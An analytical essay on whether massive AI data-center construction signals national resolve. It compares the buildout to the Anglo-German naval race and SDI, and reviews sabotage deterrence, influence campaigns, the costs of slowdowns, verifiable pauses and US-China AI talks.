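Between 1898 and 1912, Germany announced a very large naval construction program, committed itself to the program by law and hoped the result would make Britain, a richer rival, come to an agreement. Few historical cases are closer to what some people expect of AI data centers. Sondhaus's *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* describes the laws. The Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, each to be replaced automatically after 25 years. A second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. An amendment in 1906 added six large cruisers, and another in 1908 cut a battleship's official life to 20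 years and raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four, for four years. The program now came to 58 ships, after which replacements would begin. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, its architect, wanted a navy that no German parliament could legally shrink by withholding money, so he was, in Quek's terms, turning avoidable installments into unavoidable ones.

Tirpitz aimed for a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's because he accepted the view, common among naval strategists, that this ratio gave the smaller fleet an even chance in battle. He expected Britain to accept Germany as an equal once the German fleet reached that size, and he thought the expense of staying ahead would push Britain toward a settlement.

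Britain's Liberal government at first cut the number of new battleships and battlecruisers, just as Germany was raising its own. The Liberals had won the 1906 election promising lower arms spending and more social programs. The table shows the number of ships in each year's program.

| Program year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
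| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |

The jump to eight came out of the navy scare of 1909. Because the money for future German ships was already guaranteed, Tirpitz could order them months early at no financial risk, and the British suspected that he was doing so in secret. They had some evidence for this, since Germany was buying unusual amounts of nickel, which goes into guns and armor, and the arms maker Krupp had expanded. In January 1909 the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the German ambassador that Germany would have at least 13 of the newest ships by 1912, and perhaps 17 or 21. Germany had nine in service in the spring of 1912 and 13 by the end of that year. Sondhaus finds that German yards had collected materials early for two ships but had begun building only one ahead of schedule, by a month.

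The statute that convinced Britain that Germany's naval program was real also made it plausible that Germany was secretly speeding it up, and Britain responded to the suspected acceleration. Announcing multi-year chip orders could have a similar effect today if a rival that can't see inside the data centers assumes the fastest schedule the contracts allow.

The Admiralty wanted six ships, while David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, then the cabinet's leading opponents of naval spending, would accept four. The government settled on four at once and four more if needed, and that summer it ordered all eight. Australia and New Zealand paid for two others. To pay for its ships, the government raised taxes in the People's Budget and accepted a constitutional crisis with the House of Lords. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) treats that budget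 as showing Britain's resolve to stay ahead. Germany could not easily do the same, because its political system made new taxes much harder to raise.

Each side had chances to stop. In December 1908 Grey offered a smaller British program if Germany slowed down. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, drew up a plan to build three ships a year instead of four and make up the difference later, without reducing the total. Tirpitz rejected it as a humiliation. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. Germany wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war, Britain wanted a much smaller German program, and neither got what it wanted. Germany passed another navy law that year. Churchill, by then in charge of the Admiralty, promised in response a 60 percent lead in the newest battleships and two new British ships for every one that Germany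 added to its plans.

By the outbreak of war, Britain had 45 of the newest battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Tirpitz wanted two-thirds of Britain's number, which would have been 30. He had almost reached that ratio in finished battleships alone, of which History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* counts 13 German and 20 British. Yet the fleet brought him none of the concessions he had built it to win.

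German resolve was real, and the British believed in it. Tirpitz misjudged the sixth condition listed in the first section, the rival's best reply. Britain depended on the sea for food and trade, so falling behind was worse for it than an expensive race.

Historians disagree about how much Germany mattered to British naval planning. According to 1914-1918-online, scholars of German policy still stress how serious the challenge was, while many historians of the Royal Navy now think Germany mattered less than older accounts claimed. In their view, the Admiralty worried more about France, Russia, its budget and new technology until well after 1906. Sondhaus stresses party politics, since the Conservatives found the German fleet useful as an argument against a Liberal government that preferred to spend on pensions. If much of the building had other causes, the building figures overstate Britain's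 response to Germany. But the Liberals' decision to build in 1909 is hard to explain without Germany, since it was very expensive and the opposite of what they had promised.

### A shield that didn't exist

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, including some based in space. His administration planned to spend about $26 billion on it in the first five years. Nobody knew whether the defenses could work, so Soviet leaders had to decide how to interpret the spending.

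Some Soviet officials feared that SDI was cover for a first strike, while others suspected a trap to draw the Soviet Union into spending money it didn't have. A group of Soviet scientists concluded early on that decoys and extra warheads could defeat the system for far less than it would cost to build. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev told colleagues that perhaps they should stop being afraid of SDI, since the Americans were counting on their fear. Even so, he let the Reykjavik summit fail that October because Reagan would not confine the program to the laboratory. A few months later he stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles.

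Moscow did approve large programs in response in 1985. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who studied a Soviet defense official's papers, found that design bureaus had used SDI to win support for projects they already wanted, and that few of these projects got far. Gorbachev later made concessions that Reagan's admirers credit to SDI, but he also had a failing economy and his own reasons for wanting arms control. If the scientists' reading prevailed, the Soviet Union neither matched the program nor gave way to it. A state that expected better algorithms to make up for missing chips could respond to a rival's data centers in the same way.

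### Is anyone matching Stargate?

Construction in one country often follows construction in another without being a response to it. Governments and companies everywhere saw ChatGPT in late 2022 and had reason to buy chips. A program would be evidence of matching if it began or grew after a rival's, the builder's reasons for it referred to the rival, and the builder had not already planned it.

| Program | When | Size | Link to Stargate | What came before it |
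|---|---|---|---|---|
| French investment pledges | February 2025 | €109 billion | President Emmanuel Macron called them France's equivalent | French efforts to attract data centers |
| InvestAI, European Union | February 2025 | €20 billion for gigafactories | Came three weeks later | Smaller "AI factories," under way in 2024 |
| Wuhu cluster, China | 2025 | $37 billion | A supplier's executive called it the "Stargate of China" | Wuhu's selection as a national computing hub in 2022 |
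| China's national plan | June 2026 | About $295 billion over five years | None stated | A national computing network, from 2022 |
| Galaxy Campus, China | August 2026 | 120 megawatts open, 800 or more planned | Journalists' comparison | Commercial customers |

The evidence of a reaction is strongest for Europe. Six days after the White House announcement, the Brussels research institute CEPS published *Stargate and the fight for AI supremacy* (2025), which called Stargate a wake-up call and dismissed the €2.1 billion that Europe had set aside for AI factories as a drop in the ocean. InvestAI followed within weeks. Officials can't design a €20 billion fund from nothing in three weeks, so Stargate probably changed the size and timing of the announcement more than the policy. Macron's comparison is a clearer statement of motive, but he was describing private pledges, many of them foreign, which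 investors must have been negotiating before Trump took office.

An executive at a supplier gave the Wuhu project its nickname, the "Stargate of China." OODA Loop's *‘Stargate of China’ plan emerges to challenge US as AI superpower* describes server farms on former rice fields on a Yangtze island, part of a wider effort to organize China's scattered data centers and meet consumer demand for AI. It also presents the project as a response to the American lead, citing an estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power and China 15 percent. A gap that large gave China reason to build even without Stargate.

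The national plan also has older roots. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the launch of China's unified computing network to 2022, with a target of 300 exaflops by 2025. Digi.no's *Kina investerer tungt i KI*, a Norwegian summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the 2026 plan belongs to a program called "Six Networks," which also covers water and electricity. The plan therefore looks more like a national infrastructure drive than a reply to one American project. And if Trivium China is right about the plan's age, Beijing kept the same figure throughout the surge in American investment, whereas a government matching that investment dollar for dollar would have changed it.

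Private Chinese builders are growing faster. The energy company Envision finished the first 120 megawatts of the Galaxy Campus in less than a year, at about a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects, according to the analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. The headline presents the campus as a rival to Stargate, but Envision built it for two internet companies, and w.media's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI infrastructure campus in Inner Mongolia* (2026) places it in a plan for five gigawatts in deserts around the world. In the same city, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a site possibly used by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, needs 221 megawatts for computing and will need 700 in the third quarter of 2027. The site's operator says it handles training work, so it adds to China's capacity to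 race, but ByteDance would want it even if OpenAI had announced nothing.

American export controls are a more likely cause of Chinese state spending than American data centers are. The controls date from October 2022, limit what China can buy, and give Beijing a reason to fund its own chips even if it never expects to lead. CSIS argues that China only needs to concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to keep up, not match the American total. It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. A rival with that aim would respond to the size of the largest American training run and could ignore most of the other construction.

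A cleaner test would need American construction to change for reasons unrelated to AI's prospects. The credit squeeze of autumn 2026 might provide one. If American builders ran short of money while Chinese builders did not, and Beijing then relaxed its targets, a policy of matching American construction would explain Beijing's behavior better than shared enthusiasm for AI.

### Has any state slowed down because a rival built?

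No government has publicly slowed its AI development because another country built data centers. China cut back in 2025 because data halls stood empty and money had been wasted. Most countries never tried to build at the frontier. The cost of competing with the United States and China may have discouraged some, but a state that stays out for that reason leaves little evidence. The United Arab Emirates, which might have stayed out, invested in the American program instead.

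Older cases are not much more encouraging. In 1889 Britain passed a Naval Defence Act for ten new battleships, partly hoping its size would discourage France and Russia, but they built 12 between them. Germany shifted its priority back to its army after 1912, and in 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept Churchill's ratio of British to German battleships. That was a kind of yielding, but it came after more than a decade of building, and a larger German army made France and Russia no safer.

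The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better example. In 1916 the United States had begun a program of ten battleships and six battlecruisers that neither Britain nor Japan could comfortably match. At the Washington conference the Americans offered to scrap most of what they were building, and all three powers accepted limits. American construction helped bring this about because Britain and Japan could see what would happen without a treaty. But it worked as a bargaining chip, and the Americans would have had nothing to offer if they had bound themselves to finish every ship, as Tirpitz tried to do.

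### Obstruction by law and by rumor

A state that will neither yield nor keep up can try to hold the other side back. The export controls are the largest effort of this kind so far. They also show the main drawback of obstruction, because they have pushed China to build an industry that Washington cannot shut down.

China-linked operators have tried a much cheaper response. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comics about data centers and electricity bills, which they posted on X beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks they worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients include provincial governments. The campaign is therefore weak evidence of a strategy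 in Beijing, though the company may well have been guessing at what Beijing wanted.

The dispute over how much the campaign mattered is mostly between people who agree on the facts. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) concluded that the campaign did not appear to have been effective. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, sees it as part of a pattern that includes covert accounts in 2022 that posed as Texans and opposed rare earth processing plants. It also reports that Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate China-linked propagandists. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, calls China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the argument over data centers but concedes that the campaign seems to have had little effect, quoting OpenAI's finding of "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond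 its own activity."

That finding deserves some weight, because OpenAI needs new data centers and would benefit if their opponents seemed to have been misled by foreign propaganda. The local moratoriums and the Gallup survey also suggest that opposition is far too broad for a few accounts posting comics about grid prices to have caused it. Exposing the campaign may even have helped the industry. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected the exposure to strengthen Republican claims of foreign meddling, which supporters of data centers can use against opponents who have never seen a Chinese post.

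### Threatening the buildings

Sabotage is the most drastic form of obstruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argue that states can already use it to stop each other, creating a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals would treat any attempt to gain that control as a threat to their survival. Rivals could sabotage the attempt because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to put underground easily. They could start with spying and quiet interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the site as a last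 resort. In their view, knowing this would deter any state from openly seeking dominance.

On this theory, the campus that signals resolve also gives the rival a way to counter it. Instead of yielding or racing, the rival can threaten to stop the race by force.

Critics doubt nearly every part of this argument. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that the threat of attack gives a state little reason to stop, since it would lose its program either way. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also argues that superintelligence will probably arrive in many small, uneven steps, so neither country would know when to strike and each would grow more paranoid about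 the other. Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and a colleague have questioned whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart.

Watching data centers may not reveal when a rival's progress becomes dangerous either. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and buildings are poor measures of progress because a new algorithm can matter more. In its example of a false alarm, the US government sees China stockpiling chips and prepares to attack, when China is only preparing to launch a nationwide cloud service. Ten months after the article appeared, Bloomberg reported a Chinese plan for a nationwide computing network. A US government committed to sabotage would have had to decide quickly what that network was for.

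Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of the danger comes from the race itself and would exist without their proposals. They also say the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. It might push that state away from the riskiest methods, such as letting AI systems design their successors without people, or make it shift spending from research to protection. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that once protection lets projects withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles remain as a threat, and missiles aimed at a nuclear power's data centers risk a nuclear war.

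### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's Emirati region and that Iran confirmed it had targeted the facilities. According to the same article, the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that banking and payment services failed.

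*Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes the disruption as local and limited. Amazon spreads its services across buildings so that others can take over when one fails, and it advised customers in the Middle East to move their work elsewhere. A frontier training campus would be harder to replace. Its owner could save copies of an unfinished model at other sites, but would still need tens of thousands of spare chips to continue training.

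These strikes confirm that cheap drones can put an expensive data center out of action. They are poor evidence for MAIM, because Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks that had killed its supreme leader the day before, not trying to hold back anyone's AI research. It hit the data centers during a barrage across the Gulf states. Iran was also already at war, so it did not have to weigh the risk of starting one, which would make China or the United States hesitate.

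### What exposure does to the owner's resolve

The RAND objection assumes that a state which stops racing is left with nothing, but the owner of a commercial campus would still have a valuable business serving existing models. Suppose a campus is worth 80 to its owner if it keeps training frontier models and 50 if it only serves existing ones. If the owner keeps training, it expects an attack with probability *h*, and an attack would leave the campus worth nothing. The expected value of racing is then 80(1 − *h*), which is less than 50 once *h* passes 37.5 percent. If the campus had no other use, stopping would be worth nothing, and the owner would keep racing at any risk short of certainty. Inference revenue therefore makes the owner easier to intimidate, because giving in preserves that revenue.

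Exposure to attack can also make an owner less willing to back down. An owner who expects the danger to grow has reason to finish before the attack comes, and Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence first could prevent the other from striking at all. Like the garrison in West Berlin, an exposed campus on American soil could not defend itself, but an attack on it would make it very hard for a president to stay out of a war. A rival who understood that would be slow to attack, so the owner could look stubborn with less risk. A campus in Abu Dhabi gives Washington less of this protection, since an attack on it would not be an attack on the United States.

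A successful attack would remove the commitment that came from having already built. In the earlier example, a year of training was worth 30, running a finished site cost 10, and building one cost 40. An owner with a working site continues because running it costs only 10, but an owner whose site has been destroyed stops because rebuilding and running it would cost 50. The owner would rebuild only if the attack raised the value of racing above 50. This could happen, since people who had opposed a data center near them might change their minds after a foreign government bombed it.

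Governments that take the danger of attack seriously will want to spread their chips out and hide them. Mazarr recommends dispersing, concealing and hardening sites, and *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for a more resilient AI industry so that an attacker has less to gain. CSIS suggests that China might conceal large clusters at aluminum smelters or near big hydroelectric dams, where their power use would attract less notice. Hidden sites would be more likely to survive an attack and would commit their owner to racing just as firmly, but a rival that couldn't find them would learn nothing from them about the owner's resolve.

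## Whether the buildout rules out a slowdown

The signal would be strongest if building this much ruled out a slowdown, but some of the executives doing the building don't talk as if it does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that rules to slow development might mainly protect the incumbents. The executives' statements are cheap talk, but it would be strange to make them if a slowdown would ruin their companies.

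### What each kind of slowdown would cost

A government could limit training runs but let owners keep serving finished models, stop new construction but let existing sites run as before, or shut everything down. The losses from each option depend on what the chips are used for now. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a scenario in which a frontier lab uses 50 percent of its compute to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers.

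Suppose a country's chips would earn $100 billion a year, after running costs, if all of them served customers. At Gan's split, the chips serving customers earn $45 billion. The owners could earn another $50 billion by renting out the chips they use for capability research. They choose not to, so the research must be worth more than that to them, say $60 billion. Suppose also that safety research is worth $5 billion and that this year's new sites would be worth $10 billion more than they cost. These figures are invented. The table also assumes that the rival accepts the same limit, so customers don't leave for newer foreign models.

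| Limit, for one year ($ billion) | Capability research lost | Change in customer revenue | Other losses | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On training, if customers take all the freed chips | 60 | +50 | 0 | 10 |
| On training, if the freed chips earn half as much | 60 | +25 | 0 | 35 |
| On training, if the freed chips stand idle | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| On new construction | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Full shutdown | 60 | −45 | 5 | 110 |

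Some evidence supports the cheaper versions of the training limit. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool," and the company says demand has historically exceeded its capacity. But it also warns investors that its leased or dedicated equipment could suit the company poorly if its needs changed. Customers would also have to buy more than twice as much compute as before, presumably at lower prices, so the second row seems more realistic than the first.

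A laboratory may have more to lose from a slowdown than the country does. By Gan's reading of one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. If 68 percent went to capability research, and that compute is again assumed to be worth a fifth more than its rental value, the loss in the second row would rise from 35 to 48. Large cloud companies would lose less because they rent much of their capacity to ordinary businesses.

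A government that valued a year's slowdown at $40 billion would accept the training limit in the second row or the construction limit, but not a shutdown. More building makes a slowdown more expensive, but the cost of lost research probably grows more slowly than the buildout, because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research.

The limit on construction has little effect at first, because training continues on the chips already installed, but the effect grows with time. If compute would otherwise double every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a one-year freeze leaves a country with a quarter of the compute it would have had, and research moves at half the pace. A real freeze would take longer to have this effect if owners could finish sites they had already begun.

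The cheapest limits differ in how easy they are to check. Satellites could confirm a construction freeze or a shutdown, but not a limit on training, because their images don't show what working chips are doing. Cloud providers can tell training from inference, but a foreign inspector would need their cooperation, and distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder still. Data center owners could afford a training limit because they would still earn revenue from inference, but they could also return those chips to training without any visible change to the building.

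### Trying to prove restraint

A state that has built this many data centers might also want to signal restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest apply Quek's four types of cost to a case in which the United States seems about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, meaning it could get what it wanted from every other country indefinitely. They are unsure that such an advantage is possible, but a rival's fear of it might be enough to provoke an attack.

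The power-shift problem is that a promise made today has to hold after the country making it has become far stronger. If AI produced enormous economic growth, sums that look very large now might look trivial later. Public promises have the same problem. American voters might not punish a president who gained by breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish anyone in Washington.

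The type-shift problem is that a state's aims change, because new leaders take office and the same leaders may want more once they can take it. In standard signaling models, a state is either aggressive or restrained and stays that way.

Sunk costs fail here for a more basic reason. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 50 to a restrained state. An aggressive state gets the same 50 plus another 30 from dominating its rivals afterward, so it would pay up to 80. It will therefore match any sum the restrained state is willing to spend, and a rival can't tell from the spending which kind of state it faces. Installment costs have the same problem, because the state pays them whether or not it keeps its word.

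Patell and Guest see reducible costs as a better option. A state might place assets in escrow, recovering them if it kept its promise and forfeiting them if it didn't. The aggressive state would gain 30 by breaking its promise but lose a deposit of 40, so it would keep the promise. This doesn't require angry voters or foreign governments with leverage. But the deposit has to exceed the gains from domination, so a deposit of 40 would be useless if those gains were 3,000. Governments also have almost no experience with such arrangements, and whoever held the assets would have to be able to keep them from a country that had outgrown all the others.

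### Which of these problems also affect resolve

The argument against sunk costs as a signal of restraint does not apply to signals of resolve. A resolved state gains more than an unresolved one when its rival slows down, so it will spend more on a signal that works. The argument holds for restraint because the state that the rival fears will spend more to appear restrained.

The power-shift problem does carry over. Suppose a decisive lead would be worth $20 trillion to a resolved state and $5 trillion to an unresolved one. Both would spend $500 billion for a good chance at it, so the spending wouldn't show which one was resolved. High stakes also weaken the commitment that comes from built capacity. A government that came to fear a catastrophe would not keep racing just to save $35 billion a year. But a rival that believed in a $20 trillion prize would expect the race to continue even without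 seeing any data centers.

Changes of leadership matter at least as much for resolve as for restraint. Suppose Beijing is 90 percent sure that the present American government would keep racing, but only 50 percent sure that its successor would. If Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the successor will face the decision, its estimate that the United States would keep racing is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 66 percent. More spending by the present government can raise the 90 percent, but even raising it to 100 would bring the total only to 70 percent. The next president would inherit the chips and face the losses in the table above, but might not share the present government's reasons for building.

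Each new training campus makes it more believable that its owner will race. It can also make the owner's promise of restraint harder to believe, because the owner would be promising not to misuse greater power.

### States that keep a way out

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, a computer destroys the world automatically if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. This is the extreme case of tied hands. Reiter argues that real governments avoid anything like it because they fear being forced to fight the wrong war more than they value being believed. He disputes the usual view, held by Schelling and others, that states bind themselves through alliance treaties, deliberate risks of accidental escalation, and small garrisons such as the one in West Berlin.

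A government that thinks advanced AI might escape human control has a similar reason to avoid committing itself to the wrong race. Much of the buildout fits Reiter's argument. Washington has mostly offered permits it can cancel and loans it expects to be repaid, Beijing let hundreds of projects fail, and Meta signed an initial four-year lease on a campus it may use for 20 years.

Reiter argues that states avoid binding themselves, but Tirpitz persuaded Germany to do so by statute. Also, most of the binding contracts for data centers belong to companies, which signed them to obtain chips and loans, not to impress Beijing. An economy could therefore become heavily committed without any government having chosen it. Still, a government that wanted to stop could compensate the companies, and the compensation for a limit on training might be modest if the chips kept earning money.

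### Can rivals agree to slow down with the chips in place?

The economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms developing AI. Each can move at any speed from zero to one and change its speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily at a speed below one. If the more advanced firm moves above the threshold, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its competitor's does. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

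Suppose profits grow 10 percent a year if both firms race and 4 percent if both stay at the threshold, and the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. Staying at the threshold forever is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.04), or about 9.1 times current annual profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *h*), where *h* is the yearly rate of disaster above the threshold. Racing is worth 12.5 times current annual profit if *h* is 3 percent, the same as staying if *h* is 6 percent, and about 6.7 times current annual profit if *h* is 10 percent.

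A slowdown also requires that neither firm have a reason to break away on its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, the firms race, and when it is high, only restraint is stable. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both favor restraint. Secrecy undermines it, because if a firm can hide a new model until it is deployed, a longer delay lets it build a larger lead before its competitor can respond.

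The firms in this model have no stock of chips and pay nothing to develop, so money already spent on data centers has no effect. A larger stock would matter if a firm developed in secret, because the firm could make more progress in the months before anyone noticed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes compute in its analysis of a pause agreed between a leader and a follower, each worried that the other will secretly continue. The follower starts six months behind, and about 81 percent of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's advances. It has less left to absorb as the gap narrows, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

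Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. One that began after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would take 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and restart.

Gan then asks whether inspections could keep up. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats undetected. A country caught in time gets 1.0, because the other restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery reaches about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent. Each country will spend at most its gain from cooperating, 1.5, on inspections, which covers about 1.74 times the inspection needed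 at the start. The agreement therefore fails when the time to catch up falls below 12/1.74, or 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

| Change to the example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries commit to the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

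The agreement weakens as compute grows, but the amount already installed matters too. If the follower had as many chips as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. The agreement needs at least 6.9 months, so in this example it would fail on its first day. China's shortage of chips thus gives Washington more time to respond to Chinese cheating. More American chips would give China less time to respond, because the United States could break away faster. Gan assumes that China's window stays fixed at 12 months, and notes that the agreement could fail sooner if that window shrinks as well.

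At least in the model, a pause that also stopped the installation of new chips would keep a limit on training enforceable for longer. That makes a limit on construction more useful than it looks in the first table of this section. It is also cheap and fairly easy to observe.

Gan's dates are illustrations, not forecasts. He says some of the values behind the payoffs are not based on evidence, and he counts the money spent on inspections but not the military secrets inspectors might learn. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In one run of his model, a follower cheats from the first day and overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the final milestone first. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

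### What the talks have produced

Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear forces when both already had very large arsenals, so a large stock does not rule out an agreement. American and Chinese negotiators have not yet publicly discussed anything comparable.

The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI, which began four months later. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) confirms that the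 two sides held the first session of the dialogue as part of their trade consultations.

After Xi visited Washington later that week, both governments announced they would set up the incident channel, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before release.

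Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they extended the principle of human control to major military operations. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead and that the agreement was unrelated to that competition. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

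A warning channel would not require either country to train less, build less or let anyone count its chips. A state hoping for a way out of the race would want one, but so would a state determined to race, because an accident or a misread cyberattack could hurt it as much as anyone. Agreeing to talk is therefore weak evidence about a state's resolve either way.

The Cold War hotline is a fair comparison. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, the researcher Dong Ting writes that during the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters to President Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to decode. The two governments set up a direct link the following year and used it in several later crises. It settled none of their underlying disputes, and both governments went on building missiles for years.

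The talks may still be useful for a later agreement. Patell and Guest point out that regular contact lets a state renew its assurances as leaders change and gives it a place to negotiate costlier commitments. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. An offer from either government to declare its large training sites, or to let inspectors into one, would be much better evidence that it is willing to slow down than another warning channel.
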